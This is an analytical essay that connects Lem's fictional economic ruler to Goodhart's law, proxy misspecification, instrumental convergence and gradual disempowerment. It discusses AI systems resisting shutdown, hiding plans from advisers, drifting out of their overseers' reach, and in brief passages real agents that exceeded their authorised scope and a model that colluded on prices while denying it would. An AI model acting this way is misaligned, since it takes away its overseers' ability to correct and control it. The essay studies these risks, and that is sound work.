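Eleven years after *Summa Technologiae*, economists described a related problem in a human regulator, the central bank. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in their countries. Money can be counted in several ways, such as cash alone or cash plus various bank deposits, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked incomes and prices most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had targeted.

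At a conference in Sydney that year, he announced "Goodhart's Law": any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He meant it as a throwaway joke, based not on theory but on what he calls "some limited empirical observation".

An invented example shows how the collapse can happen. Suppose people hold 100 in accounts that the central bank counts and 20 in similar accounts that it doesn't. The bank keeps the counted money at 100 by making the counted accounts less attractive, so customers put their new savings into the uncounted ones, which grow to 50. The bank has met its target, but people now have 150 to spend instead of 120, and prices can rise.

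The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the broader, better-known version in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lem's two fertility cases fit the two wordings differently.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the name for cases where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, the measurable quantity used in its place. They distinguish four variants:

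- *Regressional.* A proxy is never exact, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who can't play.
- *Extremal.* Optimization pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A gauge may track wind damage well until the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, and then read too low.
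- *Causal.* The regulator changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the register has taught nobody anything.
- *Adversarial.* People with other goals respond to the regulator and break the relationship. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The regressional variant is unavoidable but fairly mild. If ability and measurement error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, candidates who score 3 points above average will, on average, be only 1.5 points above average in ability. A recruiter who knows this can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the extremal variant as more frightening, because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change sharply and with little warning.

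### Secrecy as a defence against Goodhart's law

The drug in the drinking water fits Goodhart's original remark well. The economic ruler relies on the regularity that more of the drug in the supply means fewer births. This holds as long as couples drink from the tap. If the ruler publishes its plan, couples who want more children will go to the wells, and the regularity will weaken. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this adversarial, although the couples aren't trying to cheat anyone. Keeping the plan secret protects the ruler from Goodhart's effect. Tax authorities do something similar when they don't publish how they choose which returns to audit.

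*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) uses an example that also concerns birth control. Sales of wedding rings predict the number of births a year or so later, so a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without them, or have children without marrying, and the birth rate does not change. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs that people could easily drop.

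In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument, now known as the Lucas critique. Statistical relationships in an economy come from decisions that people make under the policies of the time, so economists can't use them to predict what will happen under a different policy. Steele considers Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two, because Lucas's argument still allows economists to build models that include how people will respond to the new policy.

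Lem's ruler forecasts how couples would react to news of the drug. A regulator that can predict how people will react to an announcement can also predict what it would gain by not making one, so better forecasts of this kind don't make it more honest. It might use the forecast to find a measure that works even when people know about it, such as paying couples to marry later, but only if somebody has given it a reason to prefer such measures.

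### When the target is met

Unlike the ban on rings, promoting the tooth medicine works. Births fall, as expected from the ruler's figures, and people don't try to evade the measure because they don't know there is anything to evade. The regularity could still fail if men stopped taking the baldness medicine, but the ruler's use of the regularity would not be the cause.

None of the four variants describes the link the ruler relies on. The standard of living also stays high, and an independent statistician who checked the figures would find them correct. Such a check is a practical way to tell two kinds of failure apart. When a proxy has broken, the number looks good but the thing it stands for is bad, as when a manager in a planned economy reports output that his factory never made. With the tooth medicine, both are good, and the harm is to something else.

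Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law could still cover this case if the standard of living is treated as a proxy for everything people want from their government. But the two failures need different repairs. More accurate figures on incomes and housing would expose a false report about the standard of living, but they wouldn't help couples who can't have the children they want, because those figures don't include fertility.

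### What an incomplete goal does

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this second failure mathematically. In its model, people care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are too limited for them to have as much of everything as they like. They give a machine a goal that includes only some of these features, and the machine changes the world step by step to score as high as possible on that goal.

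A budget shows what happens. Suppose that a country has 100 units of resources to divide between consumer goods, *x*, which the ruler measures, and clean air, *y*, which it doesn't. People value both equally, but each extra unit of either is worth less than the last:

value to people = √*x* + √*y*

The country starts with 20 units in goods and 80 in clean air, and the ruler moves resources towards goods.

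| Consumer goods (measured) | Clean air (unmeasured) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The ruler's score rises at every step. People also gain at first, which would encourage whoever installed the ruler, but they end up much worse off than they were at the start. If a law reserved 10 units for clean air, the ruler would stop there, at a value of 12.6.

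Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in general that if the process settles down, every feature missing from the goal, such as clean air, ends at its minimum, even though the machine isn't trying to reduce it. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by taking a little of it and putting the freed resources into something it measures, so it wouldn't have finished.

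Reaching a minimum isn't always a disaster. In the budget example, the value can't fall below 10 because there can't be less than no clean air. The better-known theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Too much change in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one feature missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the loss has no limit for any incomplete goal, however the machine searches.

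The researchers' example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. Each is given a score, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 for each. If the goal includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system can raise both to about 7.1 by letting the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the researchers' simulation, the total rose for a while before falling, and optimization eventually did harm no matter which two features the goal included.

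The model makes part of Lem's argument precise, but a proof about the model isn't evidence about a country. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that neither this work nor other research on Goodhart's law directly addresses which models would be informative about the most extreme outcomes. The most important assumption here is the trade-off. Lem's declines in intelligence and fertility fit it, since both make the ruler's job easier. The children's tails don't fit, because the ruler gains nothing from them, so the theorem doesn't predict such accidents even though Lem's argument allows for them.

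Lem's ruler also differs from the machine in the model because it is a homeostat, which keeps quantities within limits instead of maximizing them. If it only had to supply 60 units of consumer goods, it could stop there and leave 40 for clean air, where the value is still 14.1. The danger returns when the limit becomes harder to meet. If a growing population needs 95 units of goods, only 5 remain for clean air and the value falls to 12.0. Population growth also leads Lem's ruler to look for drastic measures.

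### The Twenty-Fourth Voyage

Lem told a story about a badly specified goal before he wrote either book of essays. In *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* (Lem, 1954), the space traveller Tichy visits a planet whose inhabitants, the Phools, have given all power to a machine. They want it to bring harmony to the planet and prevent mass unemployment. It turns them all into shiny discs and arranges the discs in pleasant patterns. According to the publisher's description on Bookmate, an e-book service, the Phools docilely cooperate in their own destruction. The story, also titled "Phools" in English, appeared in the collection *Sezam i inne opowiadania* and later joined the Tichy adventures of *The Star Diaries*.

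The machine meets its targets, since discs are never unemployed and never quarrel with their neighbours. Harmony fails as a proxy in the extremal sense of Goodhart's law. Order may be a sign that living people get along, but not once there are no people left. Unemployment, by contrast, really has fallen to zero; the problem is that the instructions didn't require keeping people alive.

Tichy can see the discs when he lands, which shows that a badly specified goal can do terrible harm without either kind of concealment. The story is good satire but a weaker argument than the tooth medicine example, because its harm is easy to anticipate. Anyone drafting the machine's instructions could add that the inhabitants must survive as they are, but it is much harder to write a rule against an unnoticed interaction between two medicines.

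### Adding to the goal

The obvious fix is to measure more. Adding clean air to the goal completely solves the problem in the budget example, because nothing else is at stake. In a real country, something else is always at stake, and resources can move away from whatever the goal still leaves out.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, since both must turn their intentions into terms that someone can carry out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that contracts leave things out because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of every possibility costs too much. A court can supply a missing term after a dispute, but a dispute starts only when someone notices a loss, so couples who don't know that a medicine has lowered their fertility won't bring a case.

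Adding variables is still worthwhile because it removes the harms people can identify, though Lem's point remains that nobody can identify all of them.

### Leaving everything else alone

Designers could instead forbid the machine to change anything outside its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine can hold constant every feature its goal leaves out, and the goal correctly values the features it includes, every gain in the machine's score is a real gain for people.

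The machine may then be able to do very little. With 20 units in goods and 80 in clean air, it can't increase goods without taking from the air. It can do more if it measures two things. Suppose these have 10 and 40 units, an unmeasured third has 50, and people value each at the square root of its amount. The machine can move the measured two to 25 each, which raises the total value from 16.6 to 17.1 without changing the third.

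It is harder to protect something that isn't on any list. One proposal is to penalise the machine for making the world very different from what it would have been without the machine. This needs no list of harms, which is an advantage against Lem's argument. But somebody must still choose which differences to record, and the machine must predict them. The ruler's figures don't cover mutated genes, so a penalty calculated from those figures would ignore mutated genes too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain difficult to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of features.

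### Changing the goal in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other main remedy is for people to update the goal as the machine works. In the budget example, one more unit of goods is at first worth about 0.11 to people, and the unit of clean air it replaces is worth about 0.06, so the machine is right to pursue goods. At 50 units of each, one more unit of either is worth the same, and people should stop the machine or give it a new goal. They prove that intervening this way reliably makes people better off if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react.

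Speed matters because information arrives late, as it did for the planners in *Dialogues*. Suppose people learn about the state of the air five years late. If the ruler moves 10 units a year, it passes the best division after three years, and by the time people find out, all 100 units are in goods and the value is 10. If it moves one unit a year, only 55 units are in goods when people find out that it has passed the best division, and the value is still 14.1.

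In the model, though, people can see the whole state of the world at every step. If they left clean air out of the goal, they can still see that the air is polluted. Under unknowing concealment they can't see the harm, as in Lem's story, where nobody realises that the tooth medicine is lowering births. Updating the goal can help with a harm that people failed to foresee, but only once they recognise it.

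### Doubt about the goal, and weaker optimization

A machine might also do less damage if it weren't certain that its goal was complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Eckersley's 2018 argument that a machine should always retain some uncertainty about its objective. Suppose that the ruler in the budget example thinks there is a 50% chance that people value clean air as much as goods, and otherwise not at all. It will then maximise

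√*x* + 0.5√*y*

which gives 80 units to goods and 20 to air. The value to people is 13.4, far better than the 10 they get from a ruler that is sure of itself. If it thought the chance was only 1%, it would leave the air almost nothing, and the value would be 10.1. Doubt helps only if the machine takes the neglected possibility seriously, which requires that it have some representation of the possibility. A ruler with no data on genes can't wonder whether people mind about them. It could hold a general suspicion that it has missed something and ask permission more often, but the board would then have to answer without knowing what the question was really about.

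The remaining reply is to optimize the measure less. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the need for this depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

Suppose that the true benefits of policies follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that one policy in 10,000 has a faulty record that adds 50 to its score. A ruler that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies will find no faulty record about 90% of the time, and its choice will then have an average benefit of about 3.2. Searching 100,000 policies gives a worse result, because the ruler will find about ten faulty records and choose the best of those policies, with an average benefit of only about 1.5. If the benefits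 of policies with faulty records averaged −2 instead of zero, the ruler's choice would average about −0.5, which is worse than choosing at random.

Developers of chatbots already limit optimization by penalising a model during training if it moves too far from its earlier behaviour. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites work showing that this penalty doesn't solve the problem when very large errors in the measure are common enough. Its formal analysis drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. That assumption fails in Lem's examples, because duller citizens are easier to keep steady, so the harm itself helps improve the measured result.

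Unlike adding variables, limited optimization can reduce a harm nobody has thought of. A ruler that accepts a slightly lower standard of living has less reason to try strange measures, and one that considers only a few hundred measures is less likely to come across a pair of medicines that interact. But such a ruler will also miss some good measures, and it could still choose the tooth medicine by chance, since promoting a dental product looks like a small, ordinary policy.

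## Instrumental convergence and the regulator that works around obstacles

People can repair a machine's incomplete goal only if they can still change it or switch the machine off. The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect a capable machine to resist both. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). They argued that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) would find many of the same means useful. A machine that is switched off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. A paperclip machine will also make fewer paperclips if someone changes its goal, and more if it has extra money and computing power. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and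 more resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his claim that even "agents that do not care intrinsically about their own survival" would often have some reason to protect it.

Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π might therefore take resources that people need, and remove people who threatened to stop it. He saw the outlines of an argument that a superintelligent machine would lead to catastrophe by default.

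### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the instrumental convergence thesis for Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle in one of three rooms. It goes wherever its long-run average reward is highest. If the four options have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. Staying on is usually best even for an agent with no fear of death, because three of the four options require it to keep running.

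Turner and colleagues proved the general point. Suppose the futures one action leads to include a copy of those another leads to, and the agent can reach these futures in no other way. Then, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), showed that in a small example much like the one above, at least three-quarters of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

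"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the best reward an agent can get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If shutdown and each of three rooms have rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown gives 1/2 on average and the best room gives 3/4. An agent that shuts down therefore has a third less power than one that can choose among the rooms.

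The theorem applies only to optimal policies, which are rules for acting that no other rule could improve on. Turner and colleagues note that real agents rarely act optimally and usually see only part of their surroundings, but they expect their main conclusions to hold anyway. They also conjecture, without proof, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

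### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Designers could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With seven Dreamland states and three rooms, the highest of the ten rewards falls in Dreamland 70% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove. A defender of the theorem could reply that a clever agent would see little difference between seven ways of counting sheep. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original count of three rooms against one shutdown state is also weaker evidence.

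Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old woman across the street and would hate to rob her. If someone swapped those values he would rob her, but it still isn't luck that he helps, because his upbringing gave him his values, as training would give an AI system its own. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against Lem's economic ruler, whose designers gave it a standard of living to maintain but, as far as Lem tells us, no values concerning the people who can halt it.

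Thorstad also argues that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks similar concerns could restrain advanced AI systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, its answer was no. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level in the pricing experiments despite its denial that it would lead sellers to collude.

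### Useful to have or worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much of his time. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be foolish to seize resources first.

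Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires. If she has only two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds that in more complicated decisions she would be biased towards actions that leave less to chance, keep her desires unchanged, or give her more choices later. For example, suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favourite one time in ten, so she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

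But a bias towards later choices can lead Sia to risk her survival. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. All else being equal, she is more likely to play. Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false but contains "some grains of truth".

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow thinks preserving desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that existing accounts support the dangerous version of the thesis.

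Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise that to 80%, leaving 10% for each. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others and maximises its expected utility will choose the strong position. An agent that valued only one outcome would even accept a risk of just under 25% of losing everything to get there, since 75% of 80% is 60%. Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivially true. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what an agent would sacrifice or risk to get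 power.

Tarsney also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one, leaving the others equally likely, or raise one to 50%, leaving about 17% for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule that one out, which makes a good result certain instead of 83% likely. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise it, which gives it a 50% chance instead of 33%.

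Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything would help with almost any goal. The thesis therefore predicts little about Lem's steel mill, which has rivals and owners, but could predict more about an economic ruler that controls every firm's regulator and the water supply. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's, but it probably will if they want different things and neither will defer. This applies to the ruler and its human advisers whenever it plans a measure they would halt.

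### What resembles the thesis in Lem

Lem's steel mill protects its survival only because its designers made survival its aim, whereas Bostrom's agents protect themselves as a means to other goals.

The economic ruler looks for another way to lower births each time its advisers use the safety brake to block a measure. It works around their decisions but doesn't weaken their power to block measures. Rewarding people for marrying late, for example, doesn't make the next measure any harder to stop.

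Lem comes closest to the instrumental convergence thesis when he suggests that the ruler would reduce the number of intelligent citizens because they make regulation harder. A population less able to understand its government would also be less able to oppose it. A machine that planned ahead might reduce the number of intelligent citizens to prevent opposition, whereas Lem's ruler could do so without planning.

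The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents that compare possible futures and choose actions for the power they would bring. In the story of the tooth medicine, the ruling machine only follows a correlation, but in the story of the drinking water, it forecasts how people would react to news of the drug. A machine that could forecast this might also forecast that its advisers would halt the plan unless it was hidden from them. Knowing concealment, as Lem tells the story, therefore uses the same kind of foresight as the agents in the thesis, which unknowing concealment doesn't need.

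### Whether blind search could do the same

A machine without foresight could still become hard to stop. Suppose the ruler has 100 possible sets of policies and picks a new one at random whenever its advisers halt it. Ninety of these sets have a 50% chance of being halted each year. The other ten happen to leave the advisers badly informed, perhaps because they cut the budget of the statistics office, and have only a 5% chance. An ordinary set then lasts two years on average, while one that leaves the advisers badly informed lasts twenty. In the long run, the share of time that the advisers spend badly informed is

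(10 × 20)/(90 × 2 + 10 × 20) ≈ 53%

although only a tenth of the sets have this effect. The ruler needs no information about the advisers. It only has to change its policies when something stops it.

This requires that some of the available policies affect the people who can halt the machine. No setting of Ashby's homeostat, for example, could keep anyone away from the power switch. The halts must also be temporary, because a searching machine can't learn from a permanent shutdown. A planner, however, could foresee its first shutdown and try to prevent it.

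Permanent shutdowns can still have a similar effect if there are many machines. Suppose that ten regulators out of a hundred happen to be hard to switch off, perhaps because a town's heating depends on them. Each year the owners switch off half of the ordinary regulators and replace them with copies of regulators that are still running. The ratio of hard-to-stop regulators to ordinary ones doubles each year, from 1:9 at the start to 16:9 after four years. The hard-to-stop regulators then make up 64% of the total, although no single regulator has learned anything.

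A machine could also learn to avoid shutdown by training in a simulation that restarts. Turner and colleagues show that avoiding immediate death in the video game Pac-Man is optimal for most reward functions. Their theorem applies however the agent finds the best strategy, and a program can find it by dying thousands of times and starting again. A country can't be restarted, but Lem wanted researchers to test policies on models that they could reset after a disaster. If they also trained the governing machine on such a model, and it lost reward whenever someone shut it down, it might learn to avoid shutdown before it governed anyone.

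The pricing programs described earlier learned by trial and error to punish a rival's price cuts, without any model of the rival. But a homeostat is less likely than a profit-maximising program to keep accumulating resources, because it stops searching once its essential variables are within their limits.

### Lem's denial that machines will revolt

Lem did not expect machines to rebel. In *Summa Technologiae*, he dismisses the idea as an old "satanic" myth and says that no intelligence amplifier will turn into an "Electronic Antichrist", a phrase he had already used in *Dialogues*. He thinks such myths come from picturing machines as human. He allows that very complex machines might develop a personality of some kind, but says it would differ from ours as much as a human body differs from a "microfusion cell". He did expect "surprises, problems, and dangers" that nobody could yet imagine.

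This is a good answer to stories in which machines resent their masters, but the thesis does not assume resentment. A machine that harmed people while calculating π would do so only because they were useful or in the way. Like Lem, Bostrom warns against expecting machines to have human motives, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. To rule out a conflict over control, Lem would also have to show that governing machines lack the foresight to see the value of power, but the ruler in his own water story has a good deal of foresight.

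Lem instead predicted a machine that stops whenever it is told to but still changes people in ways nobody has chosen. The advisers in his scenario can stop it but often don't know when they should.

The evidence available in late 2026 does not settle how far the thesis applies to AI agents. Thorstad argues that no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys instead of opening chests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported cases of more capable agents exceeding the scope their developers had authorised. An agent might do this because it recognises that a restriction stands in its way, or because its training rewarded similar behaviour. Testing agents in situations unlike any in their training could help distinguish these explanations. An agent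 that planned ahead might evade the first attempt to stop it, while one that relied on trial and error should become harder to stop only after repeated attempts.

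## Gradual disempowerment compared with a single machine ruler

Lem's economic ruler has power because a society installs it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without installing a ruler, and without any machine trying to seize power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over one task after another to machines that did it better or more cheaply. People might eventually be unable to influence the institutions they depend on, and the paper argues that this could be permanent and might even end in human extinction.

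### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. They say that two things keep these systems roughly in line with human wishes. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that the systems have always needed people to run them, which is easy to overlook because there has never been an economy or a state that didn't.

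In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, which most of them earn by doing work that somebody needs. If AI systems did that work, customers would lose those wages. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but the paper predicts that AI will compete with people in nearly all mental work. In one of its scenarios, wages rise for a while and then collapse before the last tasks are automated, so the early years would give people little warning.

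Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a harmful one spreading without healthy people to pass it on. The paper's example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

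States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think that revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. Automated police and armies would replace the people who might disobey an order to fire on a crowd.

People could lose influence while getting richer. In an invented example, a government raises 100 units a year, 80 of them from taxes on wages, so a general strike threatens 80% of its revenue. A generation later it raises 400 units, but only 40 come from wages, so a strike threatens 10%. The government can now afford to give everyone a generous income, but it has much less reason to fear the public if it doesn't.

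### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on one of these systems to correct another that fails them. They argue that if a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would come to depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so weaken the politics and culture that people would need to resist them.

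Competition could be enough to cause this without a conspiracy. In a simple example, two firms start at the same size. One has people check its machines' decisions and grows by 3% a year, while the other skips the checks and grows by 8%. After 20 years the careful firm has 28% of their combined output, and after 40 years it has 13%, although neither has changed its policy. The result depends on whether the checks prevent losses that outweigh the slower growth. If unchecked mistakes destroy half of the second firm once every ten years, it grows by about 8% per decade, against 34% for the careful firm. The argument is therefore strongest where human checks add little that the owner values, or where the mistakes they prevent would hurt someone other than the owner.

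The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get even food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Its case for the relative form is much stronger, because the absolute form also requires that governments stop redistributing or that property rights fail, and the paper shows only how these could happen.

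### What to measure and what to do

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular media people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

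Some of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose would limit AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their work. They regard these mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. Other remedies would strengthen people's influence, for instance through faster democratic procedures, better forecasting, laws that people can understand unaided, and AI delegates that argue for their users' interests. Kulveit and colleagues also want research on "ecosystem alignment", their term for keeping a whole society of people and machines serving human values. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

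### One ruler or many delegations

A society considering Lem's machine ruler faces one large decision, which a parliament can debate and refuse. Under gradual disempowerment there may never be such a debate, because the change happens through many small decisions in which no one is choosing who will govern the country, such as when a bank automates its loans, a ministry automates its correspondence, or a student asks a chatbot for advice.

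Lem came close to this picture in the essays he added to *Dialogues*, where computer networks grow together without anyone intending them to govern, and in his example of rival steel mills. A mill whose regulator needs a manager's approval before bankrupting a competitor will lose opportunities to one whose regulator may act alone. Lem presented this as a dilemma for the designers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to favour the regulators that act alone. Lem's remedy was a ruler above the mills that would make them all follow the same rules. Kulveit and colleagues also want common rules, but for countries, which have no authority above them, this requires international agreement.

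The two arguments conflict most over limited powers. Lem counted the gradual granting of limited powers to "cybernetic rulers" among the freedoms that societies have and biological evolution lacks. He evidently thought a series of limited grants was safer than one unlimited grant. It is safer if each grant can be withdrawn separately. But if the system that assesses taxes supplies figures to the system that sets benefits, and both supply figures to the system that plans hospitals, withdrawing any of them disrupts the others. The society may then have created something like the economic ruler without voting for it.

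### Opacity or lost bargaining power

Lem's citizens lose control because they don't know what the ruler is doing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people could know exactly what is happening and still be unable to stop it. If people could read the machines perfectly, the machines could not knowingly hide anything, but workers would still be unable to halt a factory that no longer employs them by going on strike. A country that still needed all its workers could be harmed by the tooth medicine, because the workers would not strike over a harm they hadn't noticed.

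The two accounts overlap on oversight. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-run administration will become too complex for people to review, that reviewers will need more AI to help them, and that oversight boards will struggle to exercise real control. Lem's board has much the same trouble. But Kulveit and colleagues depend on this point less than Lem does, because their main mechanism would still work if people could understand everything.

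### Convenience instead of secrecy

Unlike the drug in the water, the delegations don't have to be secret. Companies advertise AI products, and customers choose them because they are useful.

People can choose each step and still dislike the result. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents gains 10 by delegating some affairs to an AI system. Each delegation also weakens the town's institutions, so every resident, including the one who delegates, loses 0.02. If everyone delegates, each person gains 10 and loses 20. But each is still 9.98 better off delegating, whatever the others do. Lem's publication rule would not help, because publishing these figures would not change anybody's choice. The residents would need an enforceable agreement.

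In practice nobody has such figures. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of the harms to be hard to recognise in advance, which brings their account closer to unknowing concealment. The public can see each delegation without being able to see how much it adds to the total.

### A machine with a goal, or none

The economic ruler has a target for the whole society, the standard of living, whereas no machine in *Gradual Disempowerment* needs a goal for society. Programs that trade, hire staff and draft laws may each follow their instructions perfectly while the society they make up changes in ways that nobody chose.

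A system with no overall goal can be worse than a single machine ruler that has one. Lem's ruler would respond if people became hungry, because hunger lowers the standard of living. If power is spread across thousands of systems that each serve a different owner, perhaps none of them will detect hunger among people who aren't customers. On the other hand, an economy without a central target has no regulator to restore a fixed outcome, but companies and officials who profit from the existing arrangement may resist change as effectively as a regulator would.

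### Whether people could turn back

The harms Lem describes can outlast the machine ruler, but the board keeps its power to switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose that power, because they would have to reclaim control using votes, money and labour that no longer gave them much influence.

Automation alone doesn't show that disempowerment is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. A hospital that has automated its scheduling for ten years may need a year to train people to do it again, which is expensive but possible. Permanence would require something more, such as automated security forces that could suppress any attempt to regain influence, or an economy so dependent on machines that switching them off would starve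 people. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues describes both dangers but doesn't show that every route to relative disempowerment leads to one of them.

### Would votes and good advisers be enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, considers gradual disempowerment as an objection to its proposal for "A-corps", legal entities built around such agents. It replies that governments can redistribute the gains from automation, particularly to people who lose their jobs, and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already questioned whether that power would last. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) builds on their doubt, arguing that public outrage over selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so governments delegate more, people lose the ability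 to govern, they can no longer contest decisions, and the loss becomes permanent. Each of these five steps is plausible, but if each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be only about 33%.

Pensioners have little economic leverage, since few of them work and they can hardly strike, yet many democracies treat them generously, largely because they vote. Norway likewise remained democratic after it became rich from oil. These examples show that established institutions can protect people whom the economy doesn't need, but not how long that protection would last if the economy needed almost nobody, since pensioners live among working relatives and most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay taxes.

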